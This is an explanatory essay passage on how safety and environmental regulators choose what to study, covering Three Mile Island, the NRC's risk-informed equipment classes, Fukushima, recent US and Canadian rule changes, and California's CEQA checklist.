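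Most of the harm from the accident was financial. The Kemeny Commission put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more, and expected either no extra cancer deaths or too few to detect. It could not be certain how close the plant had come to a catastrophe. It worked through several versions of the accident in which one more thing went wrong, and acknowledged that somebody else might think of a worse one.

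### The complaint about too many rules

By 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had issued a very large body of safety regulations. The Kemeny Commission warned that rules so voluminous and complex can become a "negative factor in nuclear safety" for two reasons. Plant owners, their suppliers and the NRC had to put immense effort into compliance, and people in the industry had come to equate meeting the requirements with being safe. The first reason is resource dilution. The second concerns what people thought their job was, so extra staff would not have fixed it.

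The Kemeny Commission found the same problem among the NRC's own inspectors, whose manual was so long that many of them did not understand what they were supposed to do. Inspectors also often failed to make independent evaluations.

This evidence about attention comes from testimony and documents. Nobody counted the hours that plant staff spent on minor rules, and there was no comparable plant with a shorter rulebook. One of the Commission's findings also complicates the complaint. The plant's training programme met the NRC's standards, but the commissioners called those standards "shallow", as Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported. The rulebook therefore required too little on a subject that helped decide the outcome. A shorter rulebook with the same training standard would have left the operators just as badly prepared.

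### Large breaks and small ones

The Kemeny Commission also criticised the industry's focus on what engineers and regulators took to be the worst equipment failure, a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. They analysed that accident thoroughly and designed plants to survive it. Many then assumed that a plant able to survive a large break needed little further analysis of small ones.

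The industry had concentrated on a single hazard, as critics of long lists recommend, but it had chosen large breaks for their severity and given too little thought to how likely they were. A large break also develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, whereas a small leak can leave the operators in charge for hours. By studying mainly large breaks, engineers had paid little attention to the accidents in which human judgment mattered most.

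A better ranking already existed. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task mind-boggling because a modern reactor had thousands of safety components. The Reactor Safety Study, which Rasmussen's team published in 1975, estimated that a given reactor would suffer a large pipe break about once in 10,000 years and a small one about once in 1,000. Small breaks would therefore damage more reactor cores unless the safeguards against them were ten times as reliable as those against large breaks.

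The study also covered a sequence much like the one at Three Mile Island, in which a plant loses its feedwater and a relief valve then fails to close. By 1979, American reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission found that, on the study's figures, an accident of this type should have been expected within that time. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, made a similar point in defence of the industry. He wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident, so it gave no new reason to fear reactors.

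A similar incident had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The core survived because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Warnings about the incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The NRC had reason to be cautious about the Reactor Safety Study, because independent reviewers had found that it understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979 the agency withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. But the same reviewers had recommended wider use of the study's method. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time and had not considered most of them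 important. The agency had therefore been ranking hazards informally, and had ranked some of the decisive ones near the bottom.

### How a risk ranking works

In probabilistic risk assessment, Rasmussen's method, an analyst traces an accident from its first fault through every safeguard that might stop it. The analyst estimates how often the first fault occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails, given what has already gone wrong.

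Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses feedwater once a year, that the relief valve sticks open one time in 100 when this happens, and that operators then misread the situation one time in ten. This sequence would damage the core about once in 1,000 years. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence would damage the core once in a million years, making it a thousand times less likely than the undramatic one.

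The ranking is only as accurate as these inputs. If the analyst assumes that operators misread the situation one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the estimate for the first sequence falls a hundredfold with no change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group critical of nuclear safety standards, has argued that plant assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. At Three Mile Island, the operators' mistakes turned the leak into an accident.

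In a policy statement of August 1995, the NRC called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. The assessments were to complement the older engineering rules and defence in depth, the principle of placing several independent safeguards between a fault and the public. The agency expected the results to justify removing some requirements and adding others.

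Nine years later the NRC applied the idea to individual pieces of equipment in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), which introduced 10 CFR 50.69, a rule that operators may adopt voluntarily. Until then, regulators had divided equipment mainly into "safety-related", which carried heavy requirements for quality control and testing, and everything else. The accident at Three Mile Island had exposed the weakness of that division. The relief valve was not classed as safety-related because a second valve behind it could block the same pipe, and the second valve was not classed as safety-related because it had the relief valve in front of it.

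The current text, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in the eCFR, keeps the old division and adds a second, based on safety significance. A function is safety-significant if losing it could seriously weaken defence in depth or safety margins, or seriously raise the plant's overall risk. Together, the two divisions give four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

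| Class | Old label | Safety significance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Existing requirements stay; the operator also checks that the equipment performs as the ranking assumes |
| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | Significant | The operator must make the same check, monitor performance and report serious failures |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Many special requirements fall away; inspection, testing and repair continue |
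| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | The operator may drop the listed special requirements that still apply |

A hypothetical example is a small containment isolation valve that closes a one-inch pipe where the pipe passes through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Under the old division, the valve is safety-related.

The operator's analysts first use the risk assessment to judge how much the valve matters. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed uses two main measures. One is the plant's risk if the valve always failed, divided by the plant's normal risk. A ratio above 2 counts as significant. The other is the share of total risk that comes from accidents in which the valve fails, and a share above 0.5% counts as significant. Suppose the plant would have a large early release of radiation 1.00 times in a million years, and 1.01 times if the valve always failed.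 The ratio is then 1.01, far below 2, and if the share is also below 0.5%, the valve is a candidate for RISC-3.

A panel of experts in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation and engineering then reviews the result. The panel must consider hazards that the risk model leaves out. The operator must classify the whole system that contains the valve, not only the parts it hopes to downgrade. It must also show that relaxing the requirements for RISC-3 equipment would increase risk only slightly, if at all, and document its reasons before it drops anything.

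Once the valve is in RISC-3, the operator may stop the individual leakage tests that the NRC otherwise requires for it. The valve is also exempt from the formal quality-assurance programme, the standard inservice tests and some prescribed methods for proving that it would survive an earthquake. The operator must still have reasonable confidence that the valve would work in a design-basis accident, including after an earthquake. It must inspect and test the valve periodically, correct faults promptly and review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages.

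The rule in effect sorts equipment into tiers, and it can add requirements as well as remove them. An ordinary pump found to matter for safety can move into RISC-2 and gain requirements. But the eCFR text does not require the operator to spend the hours saved on RISC-3 equipment on anything more dangerous, so an owner could keep the savings. The rule is therefore evidence of how a regulator can rank paperwork and testing, but it does not establish that operators shift their attention to the decisive risks.

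### What regulators added after the accident

The Kemeny Commission warned about voluminous rules, but its warning did not lead to a shorter rulebook. The commission itself asked for strict federal standards, an industry programme of safety standards with independent evaluations, a separate safety group at every nuclear company and much more careful operating procedures. It also said that meeting a regulation does not guarantee safety.

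The NRC published a long action plan in 1980. Plants had to install instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves, review the design of their control rooms, improve training and put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. Several of these requirements directly addressed the causes of the accident. Others proved less useful, such as the requirement to install special systems to sample coolant after an accident. About twenty years later, the NRC began letting plants drop it because the samples contributed little to managing an emergency.

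American reactors have had no comparable accident since, and many measures of plant performance improved in the following decades. Better training, more experience and risk ranking arrived over the same period, so we cannot tell from this record how much the added requirements contributed. The record is still hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the "negative factor" passage, in which additional requirements always make plants less safe, because safety should then have worsened after 1980.

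The accident better supports a narrower claim, that regulators should judge a requirement by how much it helps prevent serious harm by a likely route. A valve-position indicator passes that test easily. To apply the test, an assessor still needs a sound estimate of which routes are likely.

### Fukushima and the missing hazard

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami over the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level, while the ground around the four worst-affected reactors was at 10 metres. The earthquake had already cut off outside power. The flood disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear, many of which were in basements, and three reactor cores melted.

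Tsunamis were on the list of hazards, and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assessed them. By 2009 it was planning for a height of about 6 metres, based largely on the historical record of earthquakes. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible if a large earthquake struck further south along the offshore trench than any in that record. Government seismologists had said in 2002 that such an earthquake could happen. TEPCO's managers considered the calculation too speculative to act on and asked a professional engineering society to study the method. The company reported the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator four days before the disaster.

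The plant's probabilistic studies focused on faults that begin inside a reactor, such as a failed pump or a broken pipe, and suggested that severe accidents were extremely unlikely. But a tsunami can disable the main power supply and all its backups at once. A model that omits tsunamis will therefore treat several generators as independent safeguards, even though a single wave could destroy most of them. An engineer who used such a model to rank improvements would have had little reason to move the switchgear uphill.

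Two failures of ranking thus reinforced each other. The risk model left out the decisive hazard, and the separate tsunami assessment underestimated it. The first failure resembles the pruned fault trees described earlier, in which people underestimated whatever the diagram omitted. A must-consider list would have prevented the first failure but probably not the second, since TEPCO was already considering tsunamis. Preventing the second might have required a rule that forced a company to act on a credible warning, or to ask what would happen if all power were lost for any reason.

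American regulators had already partly adopted that last idea. A 1988 rule requires plants to withstand a total loss of alternating-current power for a specified period. This kind of item specifies the lost function but not the cause, so it covers causes that nobody has thought of. But the specified period was only a few hours, and Fukushima was without normal power for days. After the disaster, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for longer emergencies.

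The four-class rule has a partial defence against the same mistake. The eCFR text only requires the risk model to include accidents that start inside the plant while the reactor is at full power. The operator must also consider earthquakes, floods and periods of shutdown in the classification, but may assess them by other means. The NRC instructs inspectors to check how operators classify equipment needed for events outside the model. A good panel could catch a hazard like the one at Fukushima this way, but a panel that shared TEPCO's view of the historical record probably would not.

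### The rewriting of the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale by late November 2026. The order also set fixed time limits for licensing decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It extends the logic of risk ranking by requiring the agency to adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks".

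The agency finished one large piece, Part 53, in March 2026. This voluntary licensing route for new kinds of reactor gives risk assessment a central role in deciding which equipment matters for safety. *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the NRC expects these assessments to cover external hazards as well as internal faults. That scope is broader than the minimum model in the four-class rule and closer to what the Fukushima accident suggests is needed.

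The proposal most directly relevant to required lists was at an earlier stage. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported on a 553-page draft in July. Goldberg (2026), in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, reported that the agency unveiled a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight rules on 11 September. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by mid-November.

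The NRC's draft *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would have applicants sort possible accidents largely by how often the first fault is likely to occur. The more frequent ones would be "design basis events", which call for the most demanding analysis and equipment. Rarer ones would get a lighter assessment, and some that no regulation specifically names could be excluded as non-credible. Named events, such as a total loss of alternating-current power, would keep their present treatment. The draft would also remove a requirement to analyse two accidents involving control rods and let applicants propose an alternative, making a mandatory item partly discretionary. The agency estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

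There is a good case for this, because the standard list of accidents was written for large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC says it can have limited relevance to newer designs. Applicants waste time when they analyse accidents that cannot happen in their reactors.

The choice of threshold matters, though. Loss of feedwater is a fairly common fault, so the event that began the Three Mile Island accident would stay in the demanding category. But the danger came from the combination of a stuck valve and the operators' response, and the frequency of the first fault is a poor guide to the likelihood of that combination. The NRC acknowledges that applicants could rank whole sequences instead. It prefers first faults because ranking sequences would typically involve a full risk assessment, which the older licensing rules do not require. A rare flood's category would depend on its estimated frequency,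 and TEPCO's experience shows how badly a company can misjudge that. The draft guidance also includes qualitative criteria, which could keep a hazard in the demanding category even if its estimated frequency is too low.

In October the NRC issued a final rule letting applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War had already authorised. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, and noted that applicants must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A second final rule, published on 3 November, set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026). The deadlines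 save time, but they may also give outsiders less time to find hazards the applicant has missed.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent reviewers. The Kemeny Commission wanted to strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, as a technical check. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would limit the committee to reviews the agency believes the law requires, and direct it to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it attracts significant objections. The committee's chairman has welcomed it, and skipping routine matters will give its experts more time for unfamiliar ones. But the committee would lose its periodic reviews of the NRC's safety research, where it might have learned that a supposedly routine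 matter was dangerous.

The agency will have fewer people to notice such mistakes. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time NRC staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most experienced people. Having fewer staff hours gives the NRC a stronger reason to rank its work, but the loss of experienced staff makes it more likely to rank something wrongly.

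## Canada's list of factors for major projects

The NRC can rank hazards partly because reactors resemble one another. Canada's federal assessors deal with mines, dams, ports and railways, which have much less in common, but Parliament gave them a single list of factors for all these projects. Section 22 of the *Impact Assessment Act* (2019) contains twenty lettered factors that every assessment "must take into account". The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada carries out the assessment unless the environment minister refers the project to a review panel.

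### What the twenty factors cover

Few of the twenty are hazards. They fall roughly into these groups:

| What the factors concern | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | 6 | Changes to the environment, health, society and the economy; impacts on Indigenous groups and their rights; Indigenous cultures; sustainability; climate and other environmental commitments; effects of the environment on the project |
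| The proposal | 3 | Its purpose and need; other ways of carrying it out; alternatives to it |
| Responses | 2 | Measures to reduce harm; a follow-up programme to check the predictions |
| Evidence from others | 7 | Indigenous knowledge; community knowledge; public comments; comments from other governments; regional and strategic assessments; assessments by Indigenous governing bodies; regional studies and plans |
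| Differences between people | 1 | How sex and gender intersect with other identity factors |
| Anything else | 1 | Any other relevant matter that the Agency requires |

Accidents have no letter of their own but come under the first factor, which includes "malfunctions or accidents" that may occur. The collapse of a tailings dam, which holds back a mine's waste, would belong there. Floods, earthquakes and tsunamis come under the factor on how the environment could change the project. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's guidance on these factors, *Section 22*, tells assessors to examine how damage to the project could in turn harm people and the environment, as happened at Fukushima.

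Eight of the factors require work only if someone provides input or an earlier study exists. Indigenous knowledge, for example, is mandatory only where someone has provided it. The work these factors require therefore depends on who takes part, and a project that attracts little interest may have a much shorter list in practice. These factors also offer some protection against omissions. According to the Agency's guidance, community knowledge can reveal impacts that assessors would otherwise miss. Similarly, the mining company in the Australian uranium case knew something the minister's officials had left out.

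Section 28 of the Act also requires the Agency to rank effects to some degree. Its report must set out the project's likely effects and specify which harmful effects on federal matters are likely to be significant, and how significant. The word "likely" could lead the Agency to give rare disasters too little weight. A dam with a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year might account for most of a mine's expected harm, yet few people would call its collapse likely. Section 22 covers accidents that "may occur", so Parliament evidently wanted assessors to study them, but section 28 gives the Agency less reason to put them at the top of its findings.

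Canada already had a mandatory list of factors before 2019. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012, passed as part of the *Jobs, Growth and Long-term Prosperity Act* (Government of Canada, 2012), required assessors to cover about ten factors, including environmental effects, accidents, public comments and measures to reduce harm. The law limited "environmental effects" largely to matters under federal authority, such as fish, migratory birds, federal land and effects on Aboriginal peoples. Assessors could choose whether to consider community knowledge and Aboriginal traditional knowledge. The 2019 Act roughly doubled the list and required assessors to consider both kinds of knowledge, so comparing the two laws could at best show the effect of lengthening a mandatory list, not the effect of having one.

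### How the Agency decides what to study in depth

The Agency can study some of the twenty factors in more depth than others. It sets the scope of each factor in the Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines, which it writes for each project. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's training page *Factors to be Considered*, the guidelines specify the information and studies needed for each factor, and the Agency sets the scope even when a review panel will conduct the assessment.

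A company that wanted to build a gold mine above a salmon river would first send the Agency a short description of the mine, including its purpose and the options for building it, such as storing wet waste behind a dam or filtering the waste and stacking it dry. The Agency would collect comments from the public, Indigenous groups and other governments and give the company a summary of the issues they raised. The company would respond with a more detailed description.

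The Agency then decides whether the mine needs an assessment. If it does, the guidelines might call for a model of the flood after a dam collapse and two years of fish surveys, but only a short account of effects on local house prices. They would cover alternative ways of building the mine only where the Agency thinks "further assessment is warranted". This seemingly procedural item could matter a great deal here, because dry stacking might remove the need for a large dam, and with it a decisive risk.

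The company has up to three years to supply the studies, and the Agency normally has 300 days after that to finish its report. An official told a parliamentary committee that the section 22 factors would be "scoped down" early to a subset of what the Agency could potentially examine, according to a transcript republished on openparliament.ca.

In practice, section 22 works much like a tiered list. The Agency must legally consider every factor, but it can cover one in a few sentences, and a court will usually accept a brief, reasoned treatment. This can keep minor factors from drawing resources away from decisive risks if the Agency recognises those risks during planning, when it knows least about the project. Its guidance on accidents bases the depth of the risk analysis on considerations including the project's characteristics, the capacity to reduce harm and the level of concern among the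 public and Indigenous groups, rather than on expected harm alone. Public concern is a useful signal for hazards that people can see, but only a few engineers may be worried about a weak dam foundation.

The Agency can also exempt a project from assessment, in which case the federal list of factors does not apply. Joshua Ginsberg, a lawyer at the environmental law charity Ecojustice, gave two examples in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Under the 2012 law, the Agency had exempted a gold mine near Timmins, Ontario, that could produce 4,000 tonnes of ore a day, although the threshold for a possible assessment was 600. It had also exempted a facility to store 6.64 million barrels of crude oil just outside Edmonton. Ginsberg objected that nearby communities never got a full picture of the possible harm and that the new bill kept the power to exempt. He did not claim that either project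 should have been refused.

### The dispute over mandatory factors

The government introduced the Impact Assessment Act in February 2018 as part of Bill C-69. Much of the argument that followed concerned section 63, a shorter list that governs the final decision by the minister or the cabinet. Government of Canada records show that section 63 originally had five factors:

- the project's contribution to sustainability
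- the significance of its adverse effects on federal matters
- measures to reduce harm
- impacts on Indigenous groups and their rights
- whether the project helps or hinders Canada in meeting its environmental obligations and climate commitments

In May 2018, an MP complained that ministers would consider far fewer factors than the 22 she counted in the list for the study (openparliament.ca, 2018). But two lists can make sense, because an assessor needs a broad list to avoid missing something, while a minister who has the assessor's report needs to concentrate on what should decide the case. A serious finding in the report might match none of the factors on the minister's list, although the minister must also base the decision on the report, which gives some protection.

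Catherine McKenna, then the environment minister, said in testimony on openparliament.ca that the five factors were mandatory and that each published decision would have to show that ministers had considered them. She declined to rank the factors, saying in another openparliament.ca transcript that there was "no magic formula" for weighing them. She also contrasted the published reasons with what she called a lack of transparency under the previous government. Her refusal to fix weights is easy to defend, since weights that suit a port could be absurd for a uranium mine. But it left the public relying on the minister's written reasons, which show that the paperwork was done but are only indirect evidence that ministers paid attention to the factors.

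Ginsberg thought this too weak. He told the committee that "mere consideration provides no enforceable standard" and cited earlier rulings in which Canadian judges had asked only whether an assessment gave a subject some consideration, however cursory. He said the courts had doubted whether an assessment report needed to deal substantively even with a reactor's release of liquid waste into Lake Ontario. He wanted Parliament to require decisions "based on" the listed factors and to set what he called bottom lines. These would forbid approval if, for instance, the evidence suggested that a project would cross a dangerous ecological threshold or substantially hinder Canada's climate obligations.

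In a hearing published on openparliament.ca, another witness supported the change of wording, arguing that it would stop ministers from considering whose electoral district a project was in. Parliament adopted part of what was proposed, but not the bottom lines. Under the enacted version, a decision must be based on the assessment report and "a consideration of" the factors. A minister who ignored the report would be in legal difficulty, but one who read it, gave climate change little weight and explained why would probably not be.

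Ginsberg's complaint concerns a failure other than omission or resource dilution. A minister can approve a project without addressing its decisive risk, even after an assessor has found that risk, studied it properly and described it clearly. TEPCO's managers did something similar with the 15.7-metre wave. A longer must-consider list cannot prevent such inaction, but a bottom line could. However, Parliament would have to set the limit before seeing the projects, and a badly chosen limit would block good projects or permit dangerous ones.

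### The Senate's amendments

Industry critics and many senators feared that the bill would slow projects down and deter investors. The Senate passed 188 amendments in May 2019. The committee responsible had struggled to get through the long list of proposed amendments in the time available. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2019), one senator calculated that members had spent two and a half hours on 19 of 215 proposed amendments and would need about 30 more hours. He suggested passing the uncontroversial ones in groups to save time for the rest.

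A review by a law student, Nowinka, in *Bill C-69*, sorts the amendments by theme and records the response of the House of Commons. The main ones that affected what assessors and ministers had to consider were these:

| Senate proposal | House response, according to Nowinka |
|---|---|
| Replace the sustainability factor in sections 22 and 63 with potential environmental, health, social and economic effects, plus any relevant sustainability policy | Rejected |
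| Add investment certainty and economic development to the preamble, the Act's purposes and the factors | Rejected |
| Judge a project's climate effects "on a global level" | Rejected |
| Apply a "principle of proportionality" to the time and money that required studies would take | Rejected |
| Require assessments to identify effects on Indigenous women specifically | Accepted |

The proposal on climate effects could have kept that factor on the list while giving it little influence on decisions. Almost any single mine or pipeline adds a tiny fraction to global emissions, so assessors who compared projects with the global total would have found nearly all of them insignificant. The proportionality amendment came closest to addressing resource dilution. It might have spared companies some pointless studies, but a test based mainly on cost could also have threatened the expensive work that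 decisive risks often need, such as modelling a dam collapse.

The House seems to have accepted part of the second proposal that Nowinka describes as rejected, but as a purpose of the Act rather than as a factor. Osler's *Impact Assessment Act* (2024), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, shows that before 2024 the Act's purposes included a "fair, predictable and efficient process" that would enhance Canada's competitiveness and create opportunities for sustainable economic development. That clause has the same number as the one the Senate proposed and shares some of its wording.

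Industry also gained a way to avoid the list for some projects. Companies drilling exploratory wells off the Atlantic coast did not want a separate assessment for each well. According to the Senate of Canada transcript for 9 May 2019, senators responded with amendments that would let the government exempt a class of smaller projects once it had assessed the whole region. The Act now contains wording to that effect. A regional study may be better for finding a hazard that many wells share, though it could miss a fault found at only one site.

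### The evidence on delay

Critics of the bill often cited two pipelines, Northern Gateway and Trans Mountain, as proof that federal assessments took too long. Nowinka reports one analyst's view that the long delays came in the courts, after the government had formally approved both projects, because the streamlined process had not been consultative, comprehensive or credible enough. If that is right, a short list of factors can cause more delay than it prevents. But two famous disputes are weak evidence for a general rule, and poor consultation with Indigenous peoples may explain them better than the number of factors.

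In 2019, Parliament cut the legal time limit for a review panel from the two years allowed under the 2012 law to 600 days, so the limits do not suggest that it made assessments slower. The Senate wanted 510 days, but the House refused. The legal limit is a poor measure of how long assessments take, however, because ministers can extend it and the Agency can suspend it while waiting for certain activities to finish.

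The available counts are mostly of how many projects face an assessment. Ginsberg told the committee that the law before 2012 had covered thousands of projects a year, that the 2012 law reduced this to dozens, and that the Agency had then exempted 27. West Coast Environmental Law, a group that advocates stronger assessment, says in its brief *Amendments to the Impact Assessment Act* that the 2019 Act covers about a dozen major projects a year. These figures do not measure how assessors spent their time or whether approved projects caused less harm.

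Nobody appears to have published figures on duration, document length or conditions of approval that isolate the effect of the twenty factors. This would be hard to do because Parliament changed the list, the time limits, the planning phase, the rules on public participation and the test for approval all at once in 2019, and a dozen varied projects a year is a small sample. Even a clear rise in the number of conditions could mean either that assessors found more problems or that they wrote more down.

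### The Supreme Court ruling and the shorter list for decisions

In October 2023, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada found the main part of the Act unconstitutional. The ruling concerned the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces, not the burden on assessors. According to West Coast Environmental Law's summary, the Act defined federal effects too broadly and let ministers base decisions on effects outside federal authority. If ministers could reject a mine because it generally failed to contribute to sustainability, they would in effect be judging the whole mine.

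In June 2024, Parliament amended the Act to narrow the definition of federal effects to adverse ones that are more than negligible, and to split the final decision in two. Ministers first decide whether, and to what extent, the adverse federal effects will be significant after measures to reduce them. If the effects will be significant to some extent, ministers then decide whether they are justified in the public interest. Parliament did not change section 22, so the study still covers all twenty factors.

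| Law | Factors for the study | Rule for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 act | About ten | Ministers decide whether significant adverse environmental effects are "justified in the circumstances"; no list of factors |
| Impact Assessment Act, 2019 | Twenty | Ministers decide whether adverse effects are in the public interest, with five required factors |
| Impact Assessment Act after the 2024 amendments | The same twenty | Ministers decide how significant the adverse federal effects are, then whether they are justified, with three required factors |

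The two factors removed from section 63, significance and measures to reduce harm, are now part of the first step. This probably gives serious harm more prominence, because ministers must now reach a conclusion on it before they consider anything else.

The climate factor became weaker when section 63 was amended. The current version, which the Government of Canada publishes with its amendment history, requires ministers to consider how far a project's effects contribute to meeting climate commitments. The earlier version also required them to consider how far those effects hinder the commitments. Section 22 still requires the assessor to study both, so the report on a coal mine would describe its emissions, but the list for the final decision now includes only the contribution. The sustainability factor has the same gap, since it has only ever referred to a project's contribution. A small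 change in wording can therefore remove the part of a factor most likely to count against approval, even though the factor remains mandatory.

### Fewer projects under the long list

The Building Canada Act, part of the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-5* (2025), became law on 26 June 2025 and gives the government much more discretion. It allows the cabinet to name a port, pipeline, mine or other project as being in the national interest. In making that choice, the cabinet "may consider" any factor it thinks relevant. The Act lists five optional examples, none of which is a hazard: Canada's autonomy and security, economic and other benefits, the likelihood that the project will succeed, the interests of Indigenous peoples, and clean growth and climate objectives.

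Once the cabinet has named a project, a minister can issue a single document that counts as all the required federal approvals. *Bill C-5*, a summary by the Assembly of First Nations, reports that the law also exempts these projects from significant parts of the Impact Assessment Act. West Coast Environmental Law's *What You Need to Know About Bill C-5* (2025) gives the answer "It depends" to the question of whether they will still go through an impact assessment. Where an assessment does take place, the cabinet may already have committed itself to the project, so assessors could study a decisive risk thoroughly and still influence little more than the conditions of approval.

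The government then reduced the number of projects that fall under section 22. On 3 September 2026 it removed seven types of energy project from the Act, including pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders, according to Mondaq's *Government Of Canada Makes Significant Changes To Energy Project Approvals Process* (2026). The Canada Energy Regulator now reviews those pipelines and power lines alone under its own statute. That statute lists many of the same factors, but Nowinka noted in 2019 that it did not mention climate commitments. The regulator's reviews still typically cover greenhouse gas emissions and climate change. For pipelines, however, climate may no longer be a factor that the law names, which would make it easier for the regulator to stop examining it.

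Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act, would change the process again. Percival's *Canada Moves To Strengthen Economic Independence From US* (2026) reports that the House of Commons passed it by 169 votes to 153 on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate. As introduced in September, the bill kept the three required factors for the final decision, according to Mondaq's *One Year, One Consultation, One Decision* (2026). Decision-makers would also have to consider whether permit conditions are technically, economically and practically feasible, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-39 Aims To Speed Up Federal Reviews And Project Decisions* (2026). Unlike most of section 22, which protects other people from the project, this new factor would protect the developer from impractical demands.

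The larger change is to the time limits, described in Mondaq's *Bill C-39, The Building Canada Strong Act, Tabled To Accelerate Project Reviews*. A company would have 365 days to complete its studies instead of up to three years. The longest standard period for evaluating those studies, which applies to review panels, would fall from 600 days to 300, and the period for the final decision from 120 days to 65. Officials could still suspend or extend some of these periods.

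The bill would leave less time for assessment, and a long list does the most damage when time is short. The government calls this a change of process and not of standards, but either the Agency will have to scope the factors more narrowly at the start, or assessors will have to cover each one in less depth. The hypothetical gold mine's two years of fish surveys would no longer fit within the time limit unless the company began them before the limit took effect for its project.

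## Environmental review in California and under US federal law

Canada's assessors work from a list in the statute and decide early how deeply to study each factor. California officials have a printed checklist, while the main environmental review law for US federal agencies has none. Comparing the two US systems gives only a rough test of whether an agency without a list concentrates on the decisive risks, because the two laws cover different projects and nobody appears to have compared how their assessors spend their time.

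### California's checklist

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies in the state to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. An agency usually begins with an initial study, and Appendix G of the state guidelines provides a sample form for it. The version in the California Energy Commission's *Appendix G* (2025) has about seventy lettered questions grouped into twenty topics, from aesthetics to wildfire. The agency gives each question one of four answers: potentially significant impact, less than significant with mitigation, less than significant, or no impact.

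Suppose a city is reviewing a plan for an apartment block on a hillside. The planner can answer "no impact" to the question about earthquake faults by citing a map that puts the site outside the fault zone, without further explanation. The planner might mark noise "less than significant" and briefly explain why. If the developer agrees to redesign a dangerous junction, the planner marks that effect "less than significant with mitigation" and explains how the redesign helps. If there is substantial evidence that the building may spoil a scenic view, and the developer cannot fix this, the planner must mark a "potentially significant impact." Even one such mark requires the city to prepare an environmental impact report, CEQA's full study. If there are none, the city can issue a negative declaration, a finding that the project will have no significant effect.

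Any question on the form can trigger a full report, whether it concerns a spoiled view or a possible release of toxic chemicals near a school. The form therefore does not rank hazards at this stage, and each extra question adds another possible trigger. Like a tiered list, though, the form does help to narrow the work that follows. An agency can leave out of the report any effect that an earlier study dealt with adequately, and a planner can dismiss an irrelevant question in one line.

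Agencies may use a different format, though they should normally answer the form's questions that are relevant to the project. They must also consider substantial evidence of impacts that the form does not mention.

Certain kinds of harm require a full report whatever the topic. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Mandatory Findings of Significance*, an agency must find that a project may have a significant effect if there is substantial evidence that any of these may occur:

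- serious damage to the environment, to wildlife or to important historical remains
- short-term environmental gains at the expense of long-term goals
- effects that are small individually but considerable in combination with those of other projects
- substantial harm to human beings, directly or indirectly

The condition about human beings is the most useful for decisive risks because it covers serious harm from any cause, including causes not listed on the form. The word "may" also sets a lower threshold than Canada's requirement to report effects that are "likely" to be significant, so a rare disaster is less likely to be left out. A developer can avoid the full report by agreeing, before public review begins, to changes that clearly remove the significant effect, so the rule can change the project itself.

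The sample form omits one of these four conditions, the one about short-term gains. That condition is vague and may seldom matter, but an official who relied on the form alone would miss a legal requirement. Some topics were also late additions to the form. An older copy held by the California Water Boards, apparently from about 2007, has sixteen topics, with no headings for greenhouse gases, energy, tribal cultural resources or wildfire. The California Natural Resources Agency (2009) amended the form in December 2009, and the current version includes all four topics.

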